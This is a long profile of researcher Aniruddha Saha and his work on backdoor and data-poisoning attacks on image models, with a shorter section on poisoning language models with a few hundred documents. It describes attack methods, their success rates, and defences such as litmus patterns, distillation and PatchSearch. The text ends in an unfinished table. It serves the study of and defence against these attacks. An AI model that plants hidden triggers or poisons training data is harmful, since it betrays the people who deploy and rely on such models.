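# Aniruddha Saha: career and research, from backdoor attacks on vision models to language model security

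## Who is Aniruddha Saha, and what does the public record say about the career?

Aniruddha Saha is a machine learning researcher who works on the security of neural networks. Saha's doctoral research at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) examined how an attacker can plant a hidden fault in an image model through its training data, and how a user might find or remove it. Saha then held a postdoctoral position at the University of Maryland, College Park. Most of the papers from that period concern large language models, including defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse) and the detection of machine-written text. The postdoc has ended, and as of December 2026 no later position has been found.

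### Poisoned data and backdoors

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples. To build a program that tells dogs from airplanes, developers show it many labelled pictures of each and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Anyone who can change these examples, known as training data, can therefore change the model's behaviour. Researchers call doing this deliberately data poisoning.

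Crude poisoning gains an attacker little because it makes a model worse at everything. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) points out that a developer who sees low accuracy on ordinary images may not deploy the model. A backdoor attack avoids this problem because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen, usually a small image patch.

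In *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision*, a talk at Johns Hopkins University, Saha (2022) explained the attack with a toy example. A developer takes a network that has learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on pictures of dogs and airplanes. An attacker pastes a small patch onto some of the airplane pictures, labels them "dog" and slips them into the training set. The model learns to associate the patch with the label "dog". It still classifies clean pictures of dogs and airplanes correctly, but it classifies an airplane with the patch as a dog. Airplane is the source class, whose images the attacker wants misclassified, and dog is the target class, the label the attacker wants the model to give them. The patch, or trigger, needs no special design because the model learns to recognize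 it during training. Saha also gave a street example from BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, in which a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign only when the stop sign has a Post-it note on it.

Backdoor attacks tamper with a model's training, unlike the better-known evasion attacks, which target a finished model. An evasion attacker looks for a change to the input that causes a mistake, such as a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture, a sticker, or a pattern on clothing. Finding that change takes computation, usually with the help of the model itself or one like it. A backdoor attacker needs some way into the training data or the training process, but can then use a trigger as plain as a Post-it note. A developer can test a backdoored model on any number of ordinary images without learning anything about the backdoor, because the model passes those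 tests.

In the dog and airplane case, a careful person could still spot the poisoned image, because it shows an airplane labeled "dog" and has an odd patch on it. In a clean-label attack, checking the labels no longer helps, because every altered training image has a label that looks correct. In the hidden trigger attack of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, the poisoned images also have no visible patch.

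In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) described two ways an attacker could deliver a backdoor. The attacker can post poisoned images publicly for others to download, or train a model on poisoned data and distribute the model.

### From Bangalore to College Park

Saha's earliest listed publication, written with Bishwadeep Das, Showmik Bhowmik and Ram Sarkar and published in 2016, presents a method for binarizing document images, which means converting scanned pages to pure black and white. Saha lists it on a personal homepage, so it is not by someone else with the same name. Before the doctorate, Saha was a software engineer at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore, in a group that worked on DRAM, the main working memory of computers.

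Saha's adviser at UMBC was Hamed Pirsiavash, who works on computer vision. The first papers from the doctorate date from 2019. Grants from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation and the software company SAP helped pay for the hidden trigger paper and the self-supervised one, and the US Air Force also supported the self-supervised one. During the PhD, Saha interned at the computer vision company Matroid, Amazon Rekognition (Amazon's image analysis service) and the Bosch Center for AI. The homepage doesn't date the internships, but its other entries run from newest to oldest, which suggests that Matroid came first and Bosch last.

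The defence took place by video call on 18 November 2022. UMBC's public notice, *PhD Defense* (2022), lists the committee: Anupam Joshi as chair, Pirsiavash as adviser and co-chair, Tim Oates, Tom Goldstein of the College Park campus and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM. Pirsiavash had by then left for the University of California, Davis, and is an associate professor there, according to UC Davis' *Hamed Pirsiavash*.

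Goldstein became Saha's next adviser, but their work was connected before the committee formed. Goldstein had co-written "Poison Frogs", a 2018 paper on clean-label poisoning that Saha and colleagues credited as an inspiration for the hidden trigger attack.

Saha organised the dissertation around four questions:

- Can an attacker mount a backdoor attack that is practical? Saha's answer was the hidden trigger attack.
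- Is it safe to train models on large collections of public data? For self-supervised learning, which means training on unlabelled data, Saha found that poisoning a small part of the collection was enough to plant a backdoor.
- Can a detection method be efficient and still carry over from one model to another? Saha and co-authors proposed Universal Litmus Patterns, a set of specially computed images that a user feeds to a suspect model, whose responses indicate whether it has a backdoor.
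- Does the design of the network matter? Saha compared vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, with the older convolutional networks. Tools that highlight which part of an image drove a decision picked out the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks, and blocking the highlighted region made the attack much less successful on transformers.

The abstract in UMBC's repository for Saha's 2022 dissertation, *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision*, describes only the first three. The transformer study appeared as a conference paper in 2024.

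After the defence, Saha joined the Center for Machine Learning at College Park as a postdoctoral associate under Goldstein. The start date is not public, but Saha was using the title by April 2023.

The postdoc's end date is not public either, but other records narrow it down. *LLM-Generated Passphrases That Are Secure and Easy to Remember* (Li, Geiping and colleagues, 2025) gives Saha's affiliation as "Independent Researcher". The conference ran from 29 April to 4 May 2025, so the postdoc had ended by then. According to the December 2025 version of Saha's homepage, Saha was "on the job market", open to academia or industry, and the College Park postdoc was the most recent post. A June 2026 copy of the University of Maryland's *Group* page lists Saha among former lab members, as a postdoc who studied "robust computer vision".

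That page lists a current employer for many former members but not for Saha. This is weak evidence about Saha's current employment, because some entries are out of date. The page still lists Micah Goldblum as a postdoc at New York University, but Goldblum is an assistant professor at Columbia, according to that university's *Micah I Goldblum*. Saha may well have found a job during 2026 without any of these pages changing.

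### Co-authors and credit

Saha's co-authors fall into two groups with hardly any overlap. Saha wrote the doctoral papers with Pirsiavash's students and a few outside partners. Akshayvarun Subramanya worked on the hidden trigger attack, a study of object detectors and the transformer paper. Ajinkya Tejankar and Soroush Abbasi Koohpayegani worked on the self-supervised attack and the transformer paper. Soheil Kolouri, later at Vanderbilt University, shared first authorship of Universal Litmus Patterns with Saha, and Heiko Hoffmann shared the senior role with Pirsiavash.

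The language model papers came from Goldstein's much larger group of collaborators. Goldstein, Goldblum and Jonas Geiping co-wrote all six in the table below. Geiping, a former postdoc in the group, has since moved to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen. Two of Goldstein's students, Neel Jain and John Kirchenbauer, led much of the work. Jain was first or joint first author on three of the six papers, and Kirchenbauer co-wrote four, one of them as joint first author.

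On machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work, the last author usually heads the group, and an asterisk marks people who contributed equally.

| Paper | Appeared | Saha's place |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks | AAAI 2020 | first of 3 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | CVPR 2020 | joint first of 4 |
| Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection | CVPR 2020 workshop | joint first of 4 |
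| Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning | CVPR 2022 | first of 4 |
| Revisiting Image Classifier Training (defence against adversarial patches) | TMLR 2023 | joint first of 5 |
| A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks | WACV 2024 | joint second of 5 |
| Bring Your Own Data! | preprint, 2023 | 6th of 9 |
| Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models | preprint, 2023 | 8th of 10 |
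| On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models | ICLR 2024 | 8th of 10 |
| NEFTune | ICLR 2024 | 10th of 13 |
| Spotting LLMs With Binoculars | ICML 2024 | 5th of 8 |
| LLM-Generated Passphrases | NAACL Findings 2025 | 4th of 5 |

Saha's role differs sharply between the vision papers and the language papers. Saha led or jointly led the first five, and it is fair to credit Saha with their results, with the usual allowance for an adviser. On the language model papers, Saha is always in the middle of the author list. A middle place can mean months of experiments or some useful advice, and the lists don't show which, so the work on jailbreak defences and text detection is better described as the group's, with Saha as a member.

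The table is nearly complete. The automatically compiled bibliography *Aniruddha Saha* has 17 entries from 2016 to 2025. It lists the patch defence paper twice, as a preprint and as a journal article, and two more entries look like early versions of the object detection and transformer papers. That leaves about 14 separate works, which are the twelve above, the 2016 document paper, and a 2024 preprint on generating poisons and backdoors with diffusion models (the technology behind many image generators). Saha's homepage doesn't list the 2024 preprint, though its subject fits Saha's other work.

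### Reviewing, talks and stated views

Three of the vision papers (the hidden trigger attack, the self-supervised attack and Universal Litmus Patterns) were selected for oral presentation, which conferences offer to a minority of accepted papers. Saha has also reviewed for most of the field's large conferences, such as CVPR, ICCV, ECCV, NeurIPS and ICLR, and for four journals, including IEEE's *Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. ICCV gave Saha an Outstanding Reviewer award in 2021.

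Saha lists three invited or workshop talks: one at Johns Hopkins in May 2022, hosted by René Vidal; one at a workshop of the National Science Foundation and the IEEE in March 2023; and one at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi in April 2023, hosted by Chetan Arora. In the Delhi talk, *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision* (Saha, 2023), Saha placed backdoors within a wider programme. The slide on future directions lists robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability under the heading of trustworthy machine learning, with no argument about how they relate. Nearly all the papers Saha led are about robustness.

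Saha and the co-authors express more definite opinions in their papers. The firmest is a warning about training on unchecked data from the web. They gave the example of SEER, a model trained on a billion public Instagram images, and wrote that they were "sure that nobody has inspected" the images. Inspecting that many images would cost about as much as labelling them, an expense that self-supervised learning is meant to avoid. An attacker can post poisoned pictures and wait for someone to scrape them, without knowing anything about the model or how its developers will train it. Saha and colleagues also note that developers gather larger and more varied collections partly to reduce bias, but each new source gives attackers another way in.

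Saha drew fairly modest advice from this. In the summary for the defence, Saha recommends that practitioners make informed choices about their training data. The hidden trigger paper concludes that the field should fix the weakness before using deep learning in critical applications where attackers may be present. The standard hypothetical example is a self-driving car that works for days and then fails to see a pedestrian when the attacker uses the backdoor. The experiments used public image collections such as ImageNet.

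Saha and colleagues also support publishing attacks, mostly by example. They acknowledged that malicious people could use their method to get backdoor access to models, and that this could lead to accidents in safety-critical systems. They still released the code, hoping that other researchers would consider the vulnerability when designing new training methods. The hidden trigger code is also public, and the self-supervised study reused its triggers so that others could reproduce the experiments.

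On the wider risks of AI, or on how governments should regulate it, Saha appears to have published nothing.

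## How did Saha's backdoor attacks on vision models work?

Saha's attacks built on an existing method that worked but was easy to spot. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested the stop sign attack with three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Detectors trained on the altered photographs labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of a clean detector's. The researchers also put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

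In the BadNets study, the user hands the whole training job to the attacker, who can alter the data, change the training settings or even set the network's weights by hand. Saha's attacks require much less control, because the victim does the training and the attacker only slips some images into the data. BadNets images also contain two clues to the tampering, the wrong label and the visible trigger.

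### Hiding the trigger

To remove both clues, Saha and colleagues adapted a method from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The method exploits the difference between how an image looks to a person and how a network represents it. A network first turns an image into a long list of numbers, its position in feature space, and the final layer then turns that position into a class. An attacker can therefore alter a picture of a dog so slightly that it still looks like the same dog, but is close to a particular picture of a fish in feature space. A human labeller will label the altered picture a dog, so when the victim trains the final layer on it, the layer learns to classify that part of feature space as dog and misclassifies the fish as a dog too.

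Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack against 1,099 different test images, and a single poisoned image was enough every time. They attributed the perfect success rate to the task, in which the final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every example.

"Poison Frogs" has no trigger. The attacker picks one fish picture in advance, and the attack affects only that picture. Saha and co-authors wanted a patch that would work on any image of the source class, including images the attacker had never seen. Their poisons therefore imitate source images that have the trigger pasted on. Let t be an ordinary image of the target class, s a source image with the trigger, and f the function that gives an image's position in feature space. The attacker looks for a poisoned image z that solves:

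minimise ‖f(z) − f(s)‖², subject to |z − t| < 16 for every pixel value

The first part moves z closer to the triggered source image in feature space. The limit of 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, keeps z looking like t, so the target label looks correct.

A poison made from one source image may work only for that image, with the trigger in that one place. To make the attack general, the team computed 100 poisons together. At each step, the program drew 100 random source images, pasted the trigger somewhere on each, paired each with a nearby poison in feature space, and moved every poison slightly towards its partner in that space. It then brought any pixel that exceeded the limit back within it. The run took 5,000 steps, about five minutes on one graphics card.

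The victim then trains a final layer on data that includes the poisoned images. These images carry the target label but sit near triggered source images in feature space, so the decision boundary shifts to put them on the target side. Many triggered source images end up on that side too, while most clean source images stay on the source side. The victim doesn't see the trigger until the attacker uses it.

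### Results on ImageNet

For the main experiment, Saha and colleagues used AlexNet, an early convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, such as unicycle (source) and partridge (target). The victim retrained only the last layer, using 800 clean images of each class plus 100 poisons labelled as the target. About one in nine target images was therefore a poison, a large share. The trigger was a 30-by-30-pixel random pattern of coloured squares, which covered less than 2% of each 224-by-224-pixel image.

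The poisoned classifier classified 98.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.3% for an unpoisoned one. On source images with the trigger, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. There were only two classes, so the classifier assigned the other 56% to the target class. BadNets-style poisons, which have wrong labels and visible triggers, were only slightly more effective than the hidden-trigger poisons, lowering accuracy to 42.4%.

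Results varied between pairs by about 15 points either way. Using more poisoned images made the attack more effective, and with 400 of them, accuracy on triggered images dropped to 21.4%. A larger trigger also made it more effective. Accuracy was 63.0% with a 15-pixel patch and 11.8% with a 60-pixel one, though Saha and his coauthors note that a large patch can simply cover the object. Halving or doubling the pixel limit changed accuracy by only about two points.

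The team also checked whether an automatic test could find poisoned images that people would miss. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry had observed that poisoned images tend to leave a statistical trace in feature space. Their test finds the direction along which a class's images vary most and discards the images furthest out along it. In their own experiments, it removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them.

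The test for poisoned images mostly failed against the hidden trigger attack. Saha and colleagues specified which class contained the poisons and used the test to discard 135 of the 900 images. It discarded no poisons in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 of the 100 poisons in the other two. Discarding 135 images at random would have removed about 15 poisons, so the test did worse than chance in nine pairs.

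The paper's explanation is that the poisons are not well separated from the clean target images in feature space. This fits the result but is a little surprising, since the attack is designed to move poisons away from the target images and towards the source.

### Where the hidden trigger attack weakens

The attack depends on the victim's network representing images much as the attacker's copy does. If the victim retrains more of the network, the feature space changes and the poisons are no longer where the attacker placed them. The team tested this on AlexNet, using poisons computed from an earlier layer. Accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three from scratch. The extra retraining therefore cut the attack's success rate from about half to about a third.

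More classes also make the attack harder. In a 20-class classifier with one source class, 69.3% of triggered source images went to the target. When the attacker wanted the trigger to work on images of any class, the figure was 30.7%, against 5% for random guessing. Saha and his co-authors think triggered images from many classes are too varied for a small set of poisoned images to imitate. In a 1,000-class classifier with one source class, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisoned images and 63% with 1,000.

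These results are respectable for an attacker who knows which network the victim started from. That assumption is realistic because many developers start from a public network and retrain only part of it, but it excludes anyone who trains a model from scratch.

### Poisoning data that has no labels

The next attack, on self-supervised learning, targets developers who train models from scratch on huge unlabelled collections. It is simpler than the hidden trigger attack. Saha and colleagues pasted a visible 50-by-50-pixel trigger onto half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They altered about 650 images, or 0.5% of the collection, and did not hide the patch because they expected nobody to inspect the images. They then trained a model to learn features from the poisoned collection, and trained a simple classifier on those features using a small set of clean,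 labelled images.

They tested six training methods. MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF all make two altered views of an image, for instance by cropping it differently, and train the network to give both views similar features. Two older methods use other tasks: Jigsaw trains the network to put shuffled image tiles back in order, and RotNet trains it to work out how far a picture has been rotated. The table gives the average number of triggered test images, out of about 5,000, that the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class.

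| Method | Compares two views | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | yes | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | yes | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | yes | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | no | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | no | 49 | 63 |

BYOL was the most affected method. When the trigger was present, its models classified nearly 30% of test images as the target class on average. The results varied widely by target, with 289 false positives for "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682 for "gas mask". Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

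Saha and colleagues think the attack succeeds because the trigger looks almost the same in both views while the rest of the picture changes, so the network can easily match the views by detecting the trigger. Since the trigger appears only with the target class, the network learns to associate it with that class.

The contrast with Jigsaw and RotNet supports this only weakly. Both methods reached about 20% accuracy on clean images, against 50% to 62% for the other three, so they may have missed the trigger because they learned poor features in general. The sixth method, a masked autoencoder, is a better comparison because it reached about 64% accuracy without comparing views. It learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, and its false positives rose only from 13 to 82. However, Saha and his coauthors point out that they retrained the whole network for this method, which alone may have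 weakened the backdoor.

Random cropping sometimes leaves the trigger in one view of an image and cuts it out of the other. The network might then learn to match "trigger" with "Rottweiler without trigger", which would be enough to create the backdoor. To rule out this alternative explanation, Saha's team ran a control in which they trained MoCo v2 with the trigger in only one view of each poisoned image. False positives fell from 461 to 52, close to the clean model's 23. The attack evidently needs the trigger in both views, which is consistent with the team's explanation.

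The attack weakened with fewer poisoned images. At a 1% poisoning rate, MoCo v2 produced 1,683 false positives, but at 0.05%, or about 65 images, it produced hardly more than a clean model. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, poisoning every Rottweiler picture (0.1% of the data) raised false positives for that class from 52 to 1,013. The trigger also made the model misclassify many images as other dog breeds, including Doberman and schipperke, so an attacker may be able to target a broad category such as "dog".

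### Training from scratch, with fewer poisons

The hidden trigger attack still did not work against networks trained from scratch on labelled data in the ordinary way. Shafahi and colleagues had already found why this case is hard. When they trained every layer of a network, the early layers adjusted until the network again grouped the poisoned image with the images it resembled, and the decision boundary barely moved.

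Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Sleeper Agent*, a project from Goldstein's circle that did not include Saha, by working with gradients instead of feature space. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each following a gradient, the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples. The attacker wants the victim's network to take the steps it would take if it were trained on triggered source images with the target label. Sleeper Agent alters ordinary target images, within the same limit of 16 per pixel value, until training on them pushes the weights in nearly that direction. The attacker works on a stand-in network, picks the images with the largest gradients, and periodically retrains the stand-in so that it reflects the poisons' effect.

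The team compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with 1% of the images poisoned. Across three kinds of network trained from scratch, the hidden trigger attack succeeded an average of 4% of the time and Sleeper Agent 80%. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent reached 44% with 0.05% of the images poisoned. Sleeper Agent did much worse when the attacker guessed the wrong kind of network. Poisoned images made using only one network, a common design called ResNet-18, worked about 30% of the time on other designs, but using several networks to make them raised this above 50%.

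Souri and colleagues also write, citing a 2021 benchmark, that the hidden trigger attack works only on hand-selected pairs of classes. Saha's own results don't show this, since accuracy on triggered images was nearly the same for random pairs (43.7%) and hand-picked ones (42.8%). They also criticize the attack, fairly, because the attacker must know the victim's network and the victim must leave it mostly frozen.

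Saha returned to the problem as a co-author of Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*. Earlier attacks began with existing photographs, and some photographs make much better poisons than others. Guided Diffusion Poisoning makes its own starting images. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, produces images of the target class while a weak extra signal steers it towards images that would make good poisons. The attacker then runs an existing attack such as Sleeper Agent on them and keeps the best results. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch:

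| Attack | 25 poisons (0.05%) | 50 poisons (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 13.4% | 29.1% |
| Guided Diffusion Poisoning | 35.3% | 47.7% |

The generated starting images also improved the older hidden trigger attack. When the victim fine-tuned an existing network, as in Saha's original study, the attack with 50 poisoned images succeeded 1.5% of the time using ordinary photographs and 17.6% of the time using generated images. The generated images also looked natural. People named the right class for 96.8% of them, compared with 93% of real CIFAR-10 pictures.

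Souri and colleagues overstate their results when they claim that their attacks bypass all seven defences they tried. The spectral signature test, which had failed against hidden triggers, cut the new backdoor's success rate from 47.7% to 16.2%, and the model lost only two points of accuracy. The attacker also needs most of the victim's training set to train the diffusion model, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario of a stranger posting a few pictures online.

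### Later attacks and larger models

Researchers still compare new attacks with Saha's self-supervised attack. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) reran it on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images and got success rates between 34% and 70%, depending on the training method. Their own attack reached 65% to 97%. Saha's attack nearly matched theirs when the model was trained with BYOL (70% against 71%), and it beat all the other earlier attacks they tested when the model was trained with SimSiam. These rates aren't comparable with Saha's false-positive counts, because the two teams trained and scored their models differently.

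Saha's one-view control showed that Saha's attack needed the trigger in both views, but the new attack shows that this is not a general requirement for planting a backdoor in this kind of training. Chen and colleagues argue that a trigger often fails because the network still recognises the object behind it. They therefore build each poisoned image from two pictures side by side, one of the target class and one of something else with the trigger on it. This layout makes it likely that one random crop shows the trigger and the other shows the target class.

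By 2026 the attack was a weak baseline. *HPE* (2026) studies self-supervised training spread across many participants. The weakest competitor in one of its tests is called "BASSL", probably short for the title of Saha's paper, and it scored about 44 points below the new attack's 99.4%. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares Saha's attack only on how visible its trigger is. It did poorly, as expected for an attack that pastes a coloured square on the picture. *DSBA* assumes an attacker who trains the model and hands it over, which is closer to BadNets than to poisoning web data.

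The most relevant finding for large models is that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained the models from scratch and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

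Saha and colleagues had suggested something similar for images. They reported their results as percentages, but noted that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a much larger dataset. If image models behave like the language models, the attack at 0.05% failed because it used only about 65 poisoned images, and a larger dataset would offer less protection than it would if the attack needed a fixed percentage. This is a guess, because Souly and colleagues did not test image models. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers give a language model before release. In some of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

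## What defences against backdoors and patches did Saha help develop?

Someone who downloads a trained network usually cannot see its training data, so they cannot check it for poisoned images. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) tried to detect backdoors without the training data, by examining how the network responds to a few specially computed images.

### A litmus test for downloaded models

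The method uses whole networks as training examples. For each of four image collections, the team trained at least 1,000 classifiers, half of them clean and half with a backdoor. They then ran a small set of images through every network and recorded the scores each network gave to each class. A simple classifier took these scores and estimated whether the network had a backdoor. Training adjusted both the classifier and the pixels of the images to make the estimates more accurate. In symbols:

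minimise over z and h: Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here fₙ is the n-th network, and cₙ is 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The images z₁ to z_M are the litmus patterns, h is the classifier that takes the scores as input, and L is the penalty for a wrong estimate. R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of R. To check a new network, the user runs the M patterns through it and applies h to the scores.

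In the 2023 Delhi talk, Saha compared the patterns to a master key. According to the team, each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and a backdoored network is likely to react to at least one part of it.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known method that Bolun Wang and others published in 2019, runs a new search on each suspect network. It looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign images to a given class. If one class needs an unusually small change, that change may be a trigger. The search needs clean images and a lot of computation, while the litmus test needs no images beyond its own patterns.

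Kolouri and colleagues made 20 triggers and used ten to train the detector and the other ten to test it, so it could not succeed by memorising triggers. For the traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, they also tested it on new pairs of source and target classes. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the best result for each method with one, five or ten images. Neural Cleanse has a single result because it uses no fixed images.

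| Images the networks classify | Random noise images | Neural Cleanse variant | Litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, VGG networks | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| German traffic signs, ResNet networks | 0.58 | not run | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.61 | not run | 0.94 |

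A single image of random noise already reached 0.94 on MNIST, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. Optimising the patterns made a large difference on the other collections.

The comparison with Neural Cleanse is less certain because the team tested their own variant of it. They gave it the size of the trigger, which should help it, but made it search every pair of source and target classes. The original method searches once per class, so with 43 traffic sign classes the variant ran 1,806 searches instead of 43. The extra searches probably explain some of the difference in speed. The litmus test took about 20 milliseconds per network, while the variant took 30 minutes. The 20 milliseconds also excludes the time spent training the thousands of networks that the litmus test learns from.

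### How far the litmus test carries over

The test was weaker on networks of unfamiliar design. The team computed patterns on one VGG design (an older kind of convolutional network) and tried them on traffic sign networks with varied numbers of layers and units. The AUC was 0.83 on other VGG networks and 0.73 on ResNets, a newer kind. Patterns computed on ResNets reached 0.83 on other ResNets and 0.75 on VGG networks. Changing the trigger size had a similar effect, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.83. In its notice of the thesis defence, UMBC describes images that reveal a backdoor when run through "any model", which overstates these results.

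The team also tried an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who has the patterns and the classifier trains the backdoored network to pass the test. The attack succeeded. The backdoored networks' outputs still differed from those of clean networks, so a detector trained on such examples might catch them, but an attacker could then adapt again.

A larger difficulty is building the training set, because the defender has to train hundreds of backdoored networks for each task and guess what real attackers will do. All the backdoors in the study used small patches, so the results don't show whether the test would catch a trigger that warps or tints the whole picture.

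Recent detection research cites the litmus patterns but has moved towards other methods. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, list them as an early method that needs no data, but leave them out of their comparison with seven other detectors. They criticise detectors trained on known attacks for generalising poorly, an objection that also applies to the litmus patterns. Their own detector, DFBScanner, looks for unusual statistics in the weights of the final layer, where a backdoor has to raise one class's score. It does this without running the network. On 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, it caught 97% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean networks, taking about a millisecond per network.

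In that test, Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor on MNIST but only 53% to 70% on the other three image datasets. It detected BadNets-style patches well but missed subtler triggers. However, DFBScanner still needs example networks. Yu and colleagues used 864 backdoored and 160 clean networks to choose its statistics and thresholds.

### Removing a backdoor from a self-supervised model

When a detector finds a backdoor, users may prefer to repair the model rather than discard it. In the self-supervised study, Saha and colleagues tried to do this with distillation, training a new "student" network to imitate the backdoored model, called the "teacher". The student trains only on clean images, so it isn't trained to copy the teacher's response to the trigger. Earlier researchers had used the same idea on models trained with labels.

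The team used CompRess, a distillation method from Pirsiavash's group, because a self-supervised teacher lacks the class scores that ordinary distillation copies. CompRess picks a random set of reference images and measures how similar the teacher's representation of each new image is to its representation of each reference image. The student learns to reproduce this pattern of similarities.

The team tested the defence on MoCo v2 models from their strongest attack, which poisoned 1% of the training images. The table shows the results for different amounts of clean data, given as a share of ImageNet-100, and for PatchSearch, a later defence tested in the same setting.

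| Defence | Clean data needed | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, triggered images | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 |
| Distillation | 25% | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | none | 49.4% | 45.9% | 50 |

Distillation removed nearly all the false positives in every case, but using a quarter of ImageNet-100 required about 32,000 images known to be clean, and the student still lost 5.5 points of accuracy. In the Delhi talk, Saha highlighted how well the defence worked with only 5% clean data. It did remove nearly all the false positives at that level, but the student was less accurate than the undefended model even on images with the trigger.

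PatchSearch avoids the need for clean data by finding the poisoned images and removing them. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, developed it at UC Davis and Meta AI. Pirsiavash is a co-author, and the team thank Saha for discussions. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and sort the images into 1,000 clusters by their features. Poisoned images tend to end up together.
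2. In a sample of images from each cluster, find the small patch that most strongly ties the image to its cluster.
3. Paste that patch onto 1,000 other images and count how many jump to the same cluster. A trigger moves many of them, and an ordinary patch moves few.
4. Drop the least suspicious quarter of the clusters and repeat, so that only about 6% of the images need scoring.
5. Train a classifier to recognise the 20 most suspicious patches, use it to remove images from the whole collection, and train a new model on the rest.

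In one test with 0.5% of the images poisoned, the classifier found 98% of the poisons. About four in ten of the images it removed were clean, but this hardly affected the final model. For most users PatchSearch looks like the better choice, although it requires training the model twice. It also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, and it can miss a weak attack. The researchers could not find the poisons reliably using a small MoCo v2 model, so they searched with a larger model that was easier to attack.

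Tejankar and colleagues also provided evidence on whether the masked autoencoder resisted Saha's attack only because the team had retrained the whole network. Retraining a whole backdoored MoCo v3 model reduced false positives from 1,709 to 686. A masked autoencoder of the same design, retrained in the same way, produced only 98, though that figure is averaged over four target classes instead of ten. Retraining therefore helps, but the autoencoder also seems to have some resistance of its own.

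### Covering the trigger in vision transformers

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) takes a simpler approach, covering the trigger when it appears. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and uses a mechanism called attention to work out how much each square should influence the others. The researchers planted hidden-trigger backdoors in several networks by retraining only the final layer on ImageNet with 600 poisoned images. They then used interpretation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer.

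The maps highlighted the trigger much more reliably in transformers than in convolutional networks. The team placed a square the size of the trigger on the brightest point and measured its overlap with the trigger, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The overlap was 0.47 for ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, and 0.66 for CaiT, a deeper one, compared with 0.19 for VGG16 and 0.04 for ResNet-50.

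The defence puts a black square on the brightest point and runs the network again. The preprint gives these results, averaged over ten pairs of classes:

| Network | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
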